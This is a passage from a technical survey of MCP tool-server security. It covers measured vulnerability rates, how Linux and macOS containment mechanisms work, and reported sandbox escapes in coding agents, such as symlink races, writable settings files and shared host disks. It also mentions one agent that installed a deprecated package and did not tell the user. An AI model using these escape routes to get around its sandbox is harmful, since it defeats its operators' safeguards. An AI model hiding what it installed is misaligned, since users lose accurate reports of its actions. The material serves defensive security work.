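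The census gives no rate for path traversal because none of its eight categories covers it. Its figure for all high-severity problems is much higher, at 11.14% of servers before correction and roughly 7.6% after. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper access controls, which is a different problem from injection.

### An earlier search across several registries

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025 and reported 833 vulnerable ones. They searched for code flaws only in servers from four of the registries, so 833 out of 67,057 (1.2%) is not the rate they found.

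Their tool, MCPInspect, ran the code scanner Semgrep with its standard rules and checked whether each match fell inside a tool's code. It extracted tools in about 31,000 cases across the four registries, so the 833 detections are about 2.7%. The rate was 1.2% for MCP Store and 4.44% for mcp.so. The total of 833 is the sum of the four registries' results and may include duplicates, because the same server can appear in several registries.

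Li and Gao checked 41 of the 377 servers flagged on mcp.so and confirmed flaws in 37 (90%). They counted a flaw as real if a tool's argument reached a dangerous call without validation. The criterion covered code injection, as in a charting tool that passed its argument to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. They don't give separate totals for command injection or path traversal.

Kraishan reports that an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues found what they called general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. He cautions that differences between this figure and others may reflect differences in the scanners as much as in the servers.

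### Tests of servers on the internet

The studies above began with published code, whereas *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers already running on the public internet. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 such servers using sources such as package registries, certificate records and internet-wide scans. He ran automated tests on 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities after checking them by hand.

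The 68 are individual flaws, and one server can have several, so they don't show that 16% of the servers were vulnerable. The 68 also include SSRF, SQL injection and text that changes a model's instructions, and Padilla doesn't give a total for each type.

He does list 38 servers under "command injection", but automated tests produced that count, and he warns that such counts are estimates. The category also includes SQL injection, and one of his main examples is a database flaw. Another 24 servers appear under a category that covers path traversal through resource addresses and through cursors, the markers a client sends to request the next page of results. The tests could treat a change in the length of a reply as a sign of path traversal, but that is much weaker evidence than reading a file outside the allowed directory.

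Padilla also found that 687 tools for running shell commands required no login. Anyone who can reach a server with one of these tools may be able to run commands on it without exploiting a parsing mistake.

Padilla's results don't cover local servers, because nobody can test them over the internet. He acknowledges that local servers may make up most MCP servers in use.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
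|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | General vulnerabilities found through code analysis | 7.2% of servers |
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 extractions from four registries | Semgrep matches inside tool code | 833 detections (2.7%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | New flaws of three types with a visible effect | 106 flaws |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the internet | Flaws of many types, checked by hand | 68 flaws |
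| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry | Pattern matches for command or code injection | 1.06%, or 0.18% after correction |

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers decided what counted as a flaw. Pattern matching can find a call that starts a shell, but it can't show whether an outsider controls the value passed to it. That is why Kraishan's rate for command injection fell to a sixth of the original after he checked the matches, while his rate for unpinned dependencies (libraries whose exact version the developer didn't specify) hardly changed.

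Command injection looks similarly rare in the two studies that went beyond counting raw matches. It accounts for about half of VIPER-MCP's classified flaws. If the same share applies to all 106 flaws, the tool found about 55 cases in 39,884 repositories, or 0.14%, which is close to Kraishan's corrected 0.18%. The agreement may be partly luck, since both figures are minimums and the collections differ, but together they suggest that at least one or two published servers in a thousand have a command injection flaw.

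Studies also differ in how they treat tools whose purpose is to run any command. Sun and colleagues excluded these tools because users expect them to run commands. Li and Gao's test for a real flaw makes no such exception, and Padilla counted unauthenticated shell tools separately. A study that counts every command-running tool as command injection will report a higher rate.

Many published servers have few users or none. The median server in Kraishan's census has one star on GitHub, and 7,156 have no stars. The number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of security findings, although high-severity problems were less common in the most popular tenth of servers (7.5%) than overall (11.1%).

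Registries also list servers that no longer exist. Kraishan found 2,548 whose repositories had disappeared and excluded them from his rates. Counting them as safe would have artificially lowered the rates. Servers on the internet disappear even faster. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later.

### What these rates leave unknown

None of these studies shows what share of installations is at risk, because they count each published server once, however many people use it. Suppose two of 1,000 published servers have a flaw, a rate of 0.2%. If one of those two accounts for 30% of installations, at least 30% of installations are vulnerable. A survey in early 2025 would have counted Anthropic's filesystem server as one repository, when its path check had the two flaws described earlier.

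Estimating the real risk requires knowing which versions people run, which tools they enable, whether their agents read text from strangers, and what the server's account can access. Public repositories contain little of this information.

There is also no reliable rate for symlink traversal. Kraishan didn't look for path traversal, and the other studies don't separate flaws that need a symbolic link from those that need only `..`. VIPER-MCP probably misses many link flaws, because its attacks consist of prompts and these flaws appear only when a suitable link is already on the disk. Its code analysis also treats converting a path to its canonical form as a defence, so it could overlook a server that resolves the path correctly but then ignores the refusal, as Anthropic's did.

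Survey results also go out of date quickly. In Kraishan's census, about half of the servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. The registry doesn't record changes to the tools, so a user can't tell from a registry entry whether the code has changed since a researcher examined it.

### Deprecated servers that agents still install

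People can also keep installing a vulnerable server after its developers have abandoned it. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by the security company Glow, which read transcripts of real AI coding sessions and found agents installing deprecated servers, including some of Anthropic's old reference servers. In one example, the agent chose Anthropic's old GitHub server even though GitHub maintains its own.

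In 98% of the sessions, the agent seems to have used a package name the model learned in training. In the other 2%, users requested the deprecated package themselves. These percentages don't show how often agents choose deprecated servers, because the researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested one. The problem occurred in several coding tools and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

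Glow's researchers found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers. The most serious is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server start another program instead of the browser and run any command. A user who has approved web browsing may not be asked for permission again.

The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintain it, so they won't fix the flaw. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Such a warning may not help much, because `npx` still installs deprecated packages. In one session, an agent looked up a package, got a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

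The deprecated packages that Glow counted have been downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, and five of them are among npm's 100 most popular MCP packages. Like MCP's overall download figures, this total doesn't measure how many people use the packages, and not every deprecated package has one of the four flaws. But the total does show that demand continued after the developers stopped providing security updates.

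Companies may not notice these installations. `npx` can run a server without adding it to a project's list of dependencies, which many security scanners rely on. The four flaws also have no CVE numbers for a scanner to match. Nadav Claude Cohen, a Glow researcher, suggests that coding tools should refuse to install deprecated servers and check the ones already on a user's machine. He thinks only a fix by the package owners would protect people who keep using the old servers.

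### Evidence of real attacks

Zorz reported that nobody had yet seen attackers exploit the flaws in the deprecated servers, and TechRadar reported the same about the reference Git server's flaws. The four measurement studies examined in detail here also report no attacks on real users, but they searched code or tested servers and didn't investigate break-ins.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A command injected through a local server can look like ordinary activity by a coding agent, which often reads files and starts programs. An investigator would need a record of the tool's arguments, and ideally of the text the model had read, to connect the command to a prompt injection.

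## What does OS-level containment block, and by what mechanism?

OS-level containment applies regardless of what a server's code does, and an injected command normally inherits the server's limits. The containment mechanism determines what these limits block.

Suppose a tool server works in `/srv/work` and has two bugs:

- Its read tool accepts the path `/srv/work/notes/june.txt`, although `/srv/work/notes` is a link to `/srv/private/notes`.
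- Its search tool passes the pattern to a shell. An attacker uses this to inject a command that reads `/srv/private/notes/june.txt` and sends the contents to a computer on the internet.

If the server's account can read the private notes and nothing else limits the server, both attacks work.

### chroot

If `chroot` makes `/srv/work` the server's root directory, the server has to open the notes as `/notes/june.txt`. `notes` is a link to the absolute path `/srv/private/notes`, which the kernel resolves from the root. Because the root is now `/srv/work`, the kernel looks for `/srv/work/srv/private/notes/june.txt`, which doesn't exist. A link that stores `../private/notes` also fails, because `..` at the root leads back to the root. The `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` flag of `openat2` has the same effect on a single call, whereas `chroot` affects every path the process uses.

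The injected command inherits the server's root directory, so it can't reach the private notes by their path either. It can't start unless the new root contains a shell. But a server that runs `grep` or Git needs those programs and their libraries inside the new root, and the attacker can use anything the developer puts there.

The command can still use the network, so it can send out anything in `/srv/work`. It can also stop other programs running under the same account, because `chroot` doesn't limit what a process does to other processes.

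According to the Linux manual page *chroot(2)*, the call changes one ingredient of path resolution "and does nothing else", and nobody should rely on it for security. It doesn't close files the process already has open, and it doesn't change the working directory, which may be outside the new root. A process can also escape if someone moves a directory it is using out of the tree.

On Linux, a process needs a special privilege to call `chroot`, which normally means running as root. A process that keeps root's privileges can escape the new root directory, so the server has to switch permanently to an ordinary account straight after the call. MCP's *Security Best Practices* nevertheless lists `chroot` alongside containers as a way to sandbox a local server.

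### A separate user account

An administrator can create an account just for the server and give it access only to `/srv/work`. When the read tool follows the link, the kernel checks the target file's permissions. If only Ana's account can read the private notes, both the read tool and the injected command get a "permission denied" error. The kernel checks permissions as it opens the file, so an attacker gains nothing by swapping in a link at the last moment.

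The account can still read every file that is open to all users, and the injected command can still send the project's files over the network. This arrangement is also awkward for local servers, because the host needs permission to start a program as another user, and Ana and the server need shared access to the project's files.

### Mount namespaces

A mount namespace gives a process its own view of which filesystems are attached and where. On Linux, a program called bubblewrap can use one to build a small filesystem for the server, roughly as follows:

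1. It creates a new mount namespace, which starts as a copy of the existing one.
2. It builds a new directory tree and bind-mounts only what the server needs, such as `/usr` as read-only and `/srv/work` as writable.
3. It calls `pivot_root`, which makes the new tree the root of the filesystem and moves the old root to a directory inside it.
4. It detaches the old root and starts the server.

After step 4, the server's namespace no longer contains the rest of the disk, whereas a `chroot` leaves it attached and only changes where the process's paths start. If the read tool follows the link to `/srv/private/notes`, the kernel finds no such directory and returns an error. The injected command gets the same error if it tries that path, and it can't replace the programs in `/usr` because that mount is read-only.

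On many Linux systems, a command like this starts a Node.js file server in such a namespace:

```sh
bwrap --unshare-all --die-with-parent --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --bind /srv/work /srv/work \
  /usr/bin/node /usr/lib/file-server/index.js /srv/work
```

`--unshare-all` also gives the server its own network and process namespaces, so it has no network connection and can't see or stop programs outside the sandbox. A local server can still communicate with the host because its standard input and output stay open. `--clearenv` removes environment variables, which often hold API keys that a filesystem limit wouldn't hide.

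Creating a mount namespace normally requires administrator privileges. An ordinary user can avoid this requirement by first creating a user namespace, which grants privileges that apply only inside it. Some distributions restrict this feature. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating user namespaces, so Anthropic tells users of its Linux sandbox to add a policy exception for bubblewrap.

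### Landlock

With Landlock, a Linux process can restrict itself without administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes the procedure:

1. The process creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of access it wants to control, such as reading files, writing files or making TCP connections. Landlock will deny everything on the list unless a rule allows it.
2. The process opens each directory it needs and adds a rule that allows access to the files below it.
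3. It sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops it from gaining privileges by starting a program such as `sudo`.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself.

The process can't remove these restrictions afterwards, though it can add more. Programs that it starts inherit them.

Each rule is attached to the directory that the process opened in step 2, not to the text of a path. When the read tool follows the link, the kernel reaches `june.txt` in `/srv/private/notes` and looks for a rule on the directories above it. The only relevant rule is on `/srv/work`, which is not one of those directories, so the kernel denies access. Spelling the path differently or making a last-second swap does not change this. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2025) gives this as a guiding principle: Landlock controls access to kernel objects and leaves the filtering of system call arguments to seccomp.

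Landlock doesn't protect a private file that already has a hard link in `/srv/work`, because the kernel finds the rule on `/srv/work` when it checks the directories above that link. For the same reason, it doesn't protect a private directory that an operator mounts there. But a restricted process can't create such a link itself. According to the manual page *landlock(7)*, Landlock blocks a process from linking or moving a file into a directory where the process would have more access to it.

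The injected command can't read the private notes either, but whether it can send other files depends on the kernel version. When Landlock was introduced in Linux 5.13, it controlled only access to files. Linux 6.7 added rules for TCP, and a later version added rules for UDP, the other main way to send data. These rules restrict port numbers, not addresses. If the developer allows port 443 so that the server can reach websites, the injected command can send the project's files to any computer that accepts connections on that port.

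Landlock also doesn't control some file operations, including `stat` and `chmod`. The injected command could therefore learn the size of a private file, or change the file's permissions if the server's account owns it. Landlock's latest additions cover namespaces and capabilities (the separate powers into which Linux divides root's privileges), according to a newer edition of the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*.

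Before Linux 7.0, a Landlock ruleset applied only to the thread that enforced it and to threads created by that thread afterwards. Node.js does much of its file work in background threads, so a ruleset applied after those threads start could leave them unrestricted. A small launcher that restricts itself and then starts Node.js avoids the problem.

### seccomp

The Linux feature seccomp runs a small filter program each time a process makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and decides whether the kernel should carry out the call. When a program opens a file, the path argument is the memory address where the text of the path is stored, and the filter can't read the text at that address. It therefore can't block a program from opening the private notes through the link without also blocking it from opening `/srv/work/plan.txt`.

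A seccomp filter never reads the path, so it isn't vulnerable to races like the one that defeated sysjail. The kernel's developers chose this limit for that reason.

A filter is more useful against the injected command, because it can stop a process from opening network connections or starting other programs. The search tool has to start `grep`, but a filter can block a file server from starting other programs if it never needs to.

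Filters can also block some kinds of connection and allow others, because each kind is identified by a plain number. Anthropic's sandbox has an optional filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs use to communicate with services on the same machine. Docker is one such service, and Anthropic warns that access to its socket effectively gives a process access to the whole host.

System call filtering is mainly meant to reduce how much of the kernel a process can reach, so fewer kernel bugs are open to attack. It "isn't a sandbox", according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. An ordinary process can install a filter if it sets `no_new_privs` first.

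### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS doesn't have Landlock or Linux's namespaces. It has Seatbelt, in which the macOS kernel compares each operation with a profile of rules for the process. An ordinary user can start a program under such a profile.

Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so Anthropic tells users who want to allow writes to `/tmp` to name its symlink target, `/private/tmp`, in their settings. If a profile allows reading only `/srv/work` and the system files the server needs, the kernel follows the link to `/srv/private/notes/june.txt`, checks that path against the rules and refuses the read.

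The injected command runs under the same profile, which can also block network connections and Apple Events. Programs use Apple Events to control other applications, so a command that could send them might use an application outside the sandbox to do what the profile blocks.

Seatbelt checks its rules at each operation, so a rule can protect a file that doesn't exist yet. bubblewrap sets up its mounts before the server starts. Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and by default it denies writes to a Git repository's settings. Because the two tools work differently, this protection includes repositories created after the program starts on macOS, but it doesn't include new repositories in subdirectories on Linux. Cyata's attack on the two reference servers relied on changing the settings of a newly created repository.

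### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container combines several of the Linux mechanisms above. It has its own namespaces, usually has a seccomp filter and takes most of its filesystem from an image, a packaged set of files. The operator then mounts any other directories that the server needs. A host could use this command to start a file server in Docker:

```sh
docker run --rm -i \
  --network none --read-only \
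  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/work,dst=/srv/work \
  example/file-server:1.4 /srv/work
```

The link leads to `/srv/private/notes` inside the container, where no such directory exists. If the link stored `/etc/passwd` instead, the read tool would return the container's own copy of that file, which contains nothing about the host's users. The injected command can't find the private notes either, and `--network none` prevents it from sending anything over the network. Without that option, Docker gives the container network access, and the command can send the project's files out.

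Docker's background service normally runs as root, and anyone who can give it commands effectively has root access to the machine. Some container programs, such as Podman, can run without root by using user namespaces.

Containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker who can exploit a kernel bug from inside a container may be able to take over the host. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a program called the Sentry between the server and the host's kernel. The Sentry handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. System calls take longer as a result, and some programs that depend on unusual Linux features don't work.

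A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor provides this hardware and separates the machine from the host. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest form of separation. Firecracker, for example, creates microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly.

gVisor and virtual machines stop the symlink and the injected command no better than an ordinary container with the same shared directories and network rules, because neither attack involves a kernel bug. If the operator shares `/srv/private` with a virtual machine, a flawed server inside it can still read the notes.

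| Mechanism | What enforces it | Administrator rights needed | Shared component that must be secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chroot` | Kernel | Yes | Kernel; the process must also give up root |
| Separate account | Kernel | To create the account | Kernel, and programs such as `sudo` that grant privileges |
| Mount namespace | Kernel | No, if the system allows user namespaces | Kernel |
| Landlock | Kernel | No | Kernel |
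| seccomp | Kernel | No | The parts of the kernel that the filter leaves open |
| Seatbelt | macOS kernel | No | Kernel, and any services that the profile allows |
| Container | Host's kernel | Usually | Kernel and container software |
| gVisor | The Sentry, backed by the host's kernel | Usually, to install it | The Sentry and the kernel calls it uses |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor | Depends on the system | Hypervisor and its simulated devices |

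### Why network limits matter as much as file limits

To steal a file, an injected command has to read it and then send it out. File limits block reading only for files the server isn't allowed to access, and a useful server needs access to some. A server confined to `/srv/work` can still read the project's source code and any passwords in its `.env` file. Only a network limit stops an injected command from sending these to an attacker. A network limit can also stop the command from downloading more software or opening a connection through which the attacker sends further instructions.

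Network isolation isn't enough without file isolation. A command with no network access could add a line to the user's shell startup file, and that line would later run outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic therefore treats both kinds of isolation as necessary.

Some servers do need the internet, for example to download packages. Kernel rules usually work with addresses and port numbers, but an operator would rather allow a hostname such as `packages.example`. Anthropic's sandbox makes this possible with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on behalf of the programs inside:

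1. The sandbox removes every other route to the network. On Linux it uses a separate network namespace, and on macOS it uses Seatbelt.
2. It sets environment variables that contain the proxy's address. Programs such as `curl` and `npm` read these variables and ask the proxy to connect to `packages.example`.
3. The proxy compares the hostname with the list of allowed hosts.
4. It looks up the hostname's address. By default, it refuses if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the one that cloud machines use to obtain information about themselves.
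5. It makes the connection and passes the data along.

A program that ignores the environment variables doesn't get around the proxy, because it has no other way to connect.

By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't detect whether a connection to an allowed host is downloading a package or uploading Ana's files. For this reason, Anthropic warns against allowing broad domains such as `github.com`, where an attacker can also have an account.

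Network limits on the server don't stop the link from exposing the private notes. The read tool returns the notes to the host as an ordinary result, over the connection the server needs to function. The host then gives them to the model, often by sending them to the company that runs it, and the model may pass them to another tool. An injected command's output can leave in the same way if the search tool includes it in the result. File limits have to prevent these reads.

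### What containment left exposed in bytebot

Sun and colleagues found a command injection flaw in bytebot, a computer-use agent that was running in a container. One of its 16 MCP tools for operating a desktop, `computer_write_file`, takes a path and the file's contents. The server inserted the path into shell commands that began with `sudo`, without checking or escaping it. The researchers used a crafted path to open a remote shell with root privileges inside the container.

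They didn't report gaining control of the host, so the container limited the damage, but everything inside it was exposed. Root can read and change almost any file in a container, including the agent's own software. If an operator has mounted a directory from the host, root can normally read that too, and can change it unless the mount is read-only. The attacker can also reach any service that the container can reach over the network.

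A computer-use agent's container may hold most of what the user wanted to protect. The agent needs a browser and other applications to do its work, and the user may have signed in to email or company accounts on the container's desktop. An attacker can use those accounts without leaving the container.

Tighter settings would have reduced the damage. A list of allowed hosts could have blocked the connection to the remote shell, and `no_new_privs` would have stopped `sudo` from giving the command root privileges. The tool used `sudo` to write files, though, so the developers would have had to rewrite it before turning on `no_new_privs`.

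### What Claude Code confines by default

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a built-in sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. As of late 2026, it is off by default. When a user turns it on, it covers shell commands but not tool servers. Anthropic states in its documentation that local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The agent's built-in file tools also run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead.

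| Setup | Confines shell commands | Confines local tool servers |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | No | No |
| Built-in sandbox turned on | Yes | No |
| One server started through the sandbox runtime | No | Only that server |
| All of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime | Yes | Yes |
| All of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

The built-in sandbox therefore does not protect against a symlink or injection flaw in a tool server. Users can easily miss this because the session does have a working sandbox. None of these setups confines a remote server, because it runs on someone else's machine.

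The built-in sandbox also lets shell commands read almost the whole disk by default, including files containing credentials. It normally lets them write only to the project, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. If Claude runs a shell command to read `/srv/work/notes/june.txt`, it gets the private notes through the link, and an injected command could read them too.

Sending the notes is harder because the list of allowed hosts starts empty, and in an ordinary interactive session Claude Code asks the user before a command connects to a new host. But in the mode that skips permission prompts, it allows connections to unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. With the other settings at their defaults, the injected command could then read the notes and send them. Users can prevent the read by denying access to particular directories or by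 blocking reads outside the project.

The write limits are stricter. Even inside the project, sandboxed commands can't change shell startup files, Git's hooks and settings, or `.mcp.json`, which lists the project's tool servers. A command that could edit `.mcp.json` could add a server that Claude Code would later start outside the sandbox.

To confine a single tool server, a user can start it through the sandbox runtime, whose command is `srt`. In the host's configuration, this could look as follows:

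```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "srt",
      "args": [
        "--settings", "/home/ana/file-server-limits.json",
        "node", "/opt/file-server/index.js", "/srv/work"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The runtime blocks all network access by default and allows writes only to a few paths of its own. If the server needs to write to `/srv/work`, Ana has to add that path to the settings file. She should also deny reads of her private directories, because the built-in sandbox, which uses the same package, allows most reads. If the settings file is missing or invalid, the runtime does not start the server. Anthropic describes the runtime as a beta research preview whose configuration format may change.

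Anthropic presents the runtime as a way to sandbox servers without managing a container. A user who prefers a container can put a command like the earlier `docker run` example in the host's configuration. The container confines the server from the moment it starts, but only as tightly as the mounts and network settings allow. Two servers in separate containers can still affect each other if both can write to the same project.

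Other options put the whole agent behind the boundary. Anthropic publishes an example development container with a firewall that blocks all hosts except those on a list. Docker Sandboxes, a separate product, runs an agent in a microVM. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, with a default list of allowed hosts. A proxy outside the virtual machine keeps the user's GitHub token and gives the session more limited credentials, so an injected command can't read the token, even as root.

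### What containment costs

Containment breaks some programs that expect full access to the machine. Anthropic lists many such cases for Claude Code's built-in sandbox, including these:

| Program or task | What happens in the sandbox | Suggested workaround |
|---|---|---|
| `docker` | Doesn't work | Run it outside the sandbox |
| Jest, a testing tool | Hangs or fails, because the file watcher it uses is incompatible | Turn off the file watcher |
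| `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` on macOS | May fail to verify secure connections | Run them outside the sandbox |
| Most database clients | Can't connect, because they ignore the proxy | Run them outside the sandbox |
| Connecting to a local development server on Linux | Direct connections fail | Run the command outside the sandbox |
| `git merge` or `git checkout` | Fails if Git has to replace a protected file | Run that command outside the sandbox |
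| The sandbox itself, inside an unprivileged container | Fails to start commands | Use a weaker mode and rely on the outer container |

Most of these workarounds remove the sandbox's protection from the incompatible program. If a command fails, Claude can ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but Claude Code skips the prompt if an existing rule allows the command. An administrator can turn these retries off.

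Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so Windows users need Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, a container or a virtual machine. On any system, if the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox by default. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead.

How much containment slows a server depends on the mechanism and the work. seccomp runs its filters on every system call, and each extra filter adds some time. Salaün's rule that Landlock must not slow down processes that don't use it is a design aim, not a measurement. gVisor adds more delay to each system call, so it slows a server that searches thousands of small files more than one that mostly does calculations. A virtual machine also needs its own memory and time to start. For a tool that reads one file, these delays are probably small compared with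 the seconds a model may take to write the request.

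## How does OS-level containment fail?

Many of the containment failures that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 didn't involve a bug in the mechanism that confined the process. In some, a program outside the sandbox acted on a file that a confined process had created. In others, the vendor had shared too much of the host with the sandbox, or a configuration mistake had weakened the sandbox. The software that sets up a sandbox can also have flaws in how it handles links.

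### Confined commands and an unconfined editor

At least two vulnerabilities arose because Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools.

The earlier vulnerability, CVE-2026-39861, affects Claude Code versions before 2.1.64, according to Anthropic's advisory in MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026). A sandboxed command could create a symbolic link in the project that pointed outside it. If Claude Code later edited a file through that link, it wrote to the target without asking the user. The table shows the effect for a project in `/srv/work`, where `notes` is a link to `/srv/private/notes`.

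| Attempted write | Sandboxed command | File-editing tool before 2.1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/private/notes/june.txt` | The kernel refuses | Needs the user's approval |
| `/srv/work/notes/june.txt` | The kernel refuses | Writes to the private file without asking |

This is the same problem as in a file server with a weak path check, except that the link crosses the sandbox boundary. The permission rule accepted a path that appeared to be in the project, and a process with more access than the link's creator then followed the link. The kernel didn't block this because its limits applied only to the shell command. The attacker didn't need to deliver a link in a cloned repository, because a sandboxed command could create one at any time.

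According to the advisory, a reliable attack required untrusted text in the model's context, so that prompt injection could trigger the command. The attacker could then write to arbitrary locations and might be able to run code outside the sandbox. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when the CVE entry appeared in April 2026. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) lists two scores for the flaw, 10.0 under CVSS version 3.1 and 7.7 under version 4.0. The version 4.0 score accounts for required preconditions and some user involvement, while the version 3.1 score is based on no user involvement.

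CVE-2026-88968, a related flaw on macOS, affects Claude Code versions below 2.1.251, according to *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect* (rulestack, 2026). *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* (Jha) very probably describes the same flaw, although it gives no CVE number. In version 2.1.217, which Jha examined, the Edit tool resolved links when it checked permissions and compared the results again before writing. But after that comparison, it created any missing directories and looked up the path once more to write the file. A sandboxed process could win a race by replacing a parent directory with a link between the comparison and that final lookup.

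In Jha's control tests, the sandboxed process couldn't write to the outside file directly, the Edit tool refused a direct request to change it, and the edit stayed in the project when the directory didn't change. When the directory was replaced, the outside file changed in all three runs, and Claude Code recorded no permission denials. Jha also changed source code in a neighbouring project, where a development tool that automatically reloads changed files ran the new code. Without a program like that, the flaw let an attacker change files but not immediately run code. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 7.7.

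Jha recommends that the tool use directory descriptors from the permission check until the write. Claude Code's file tools are written in JavaScript, which has no standard functions for this, so the fix may need native code. Jha found the same order of operations in the Write tool but didn't test whether an attacker could exploit it.

Local tool servers can have the same problem. If Ana turns on the sandbox but runs an unconfined file server, a sandboxed command can create a symlink to her private files for the server to follow. Only the server's path check then protects those files.

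### Project files that other programs run

A confined process can also affect the host without a symlink. Editors and other development tools read settings files from the project directory, and some of those settings name programs to run. If the sandbox lets an agent write these files, a tool outside the sandbox may later run a program the agent chose.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings by the security company Pillar in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

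| Agent | Fault | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An unsandboxed Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had modified | Fixed |
| Cursor | An unsandboxed Git extension ran a command from settings that the agent could write | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a `.claude` settings file in the project, outside the sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The host ran a task from a project file that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but downgraded it |
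| Antigravity | The Seatbelt profile allowed everything it didn't explicitly deny | Google accepted the report but downgraded it |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's socket | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | The agent could run `git show` without approval, whatever its arguments | Fixed in 0.95.0 |

Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component outside the sandbox would later use. That clearly describes the first four rows. The last three involve different mistakes: an incomplete blocklist, access to a powerful service, and a command, `git show`, that the agent treated as safe because of its name. `git show` normally only displays information, but its options can make it do more, as with `git diff` in the reference Git server.

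The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products. The four agents come from three companies, so the three vendors presumably include Google, for its share of the Docker problem.

As in Cyata's attack on the two reference servers, a path check doesn't help, because these settings files are inside the project. Blocking writes to particular settings files works better, but a blocklist misses any name that isn't on it. In the Cursor flaw that involved Git, the sandbox protected certain paths, but Git can keep its settings in a directory that isn't called `.git`.

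Claude Code had a similar flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) reports that the tool allowed Git worktrees named `.git` and could enter worktrees outside the sandbox. An attacker could use symbolic links to make Git run a command from its settings and to overwrite files in the user's home directory, including a shell startup file. The user first had to clone a malicious repository containing a prompt injection. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and affects versions from 2.1.38 up to but not including 2.1.163.

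Cohen and colleagues suggest running helper programs under the same limits as the agent and asking the user before the agent changes any file that can start a program. They also want tools to record whether a person, a repository or an agent created each file. Pillar sells a product that tracks this, so it has a commercial interest in that last recommendation, though the other two don't depend on such a product.

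These findings concern coding agents, but a confined tool server can cause the same harm. Suppose Ana runs her file server in a container that shares only `/srv/work`, which the server can write to. A prompt injection can't make the server read her SSH key, but it can make the server change a test script. When Ana runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with all of her permissions. If she only wants the assistant to read the project, she can prevent this by mounting the directory read-only.

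### A virtual machine that contained the whole host

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs commands in a Linux virtual machine when a user runs it locally on a Mac. The user connects the folders the agent needs. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that the virtual machine had access to far more than those folders, a problem they called SharedRoot.

The Hacker News reports that the Mac's entire filesystem was mounted in the virtual machine with read and write access. Only root inside the virtual machine could see that mount, and each session ran as an ordinary user with a seccomp filter. But a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary user become root. The agent could then read and change any file on the Mac that the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

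Sharing the host's whole disk with the virtual machine left the guest's kernel as the only barrier protecting the host's files. This gave up a virtual machine's main advantage over a container, and the attack didn't need a flaw in the hypervisor.

In their demonstration, the researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent one short message. They saw no permission prompt when the agent went outside the folder. Accomplish AI estimates that the problem affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on a Mac.

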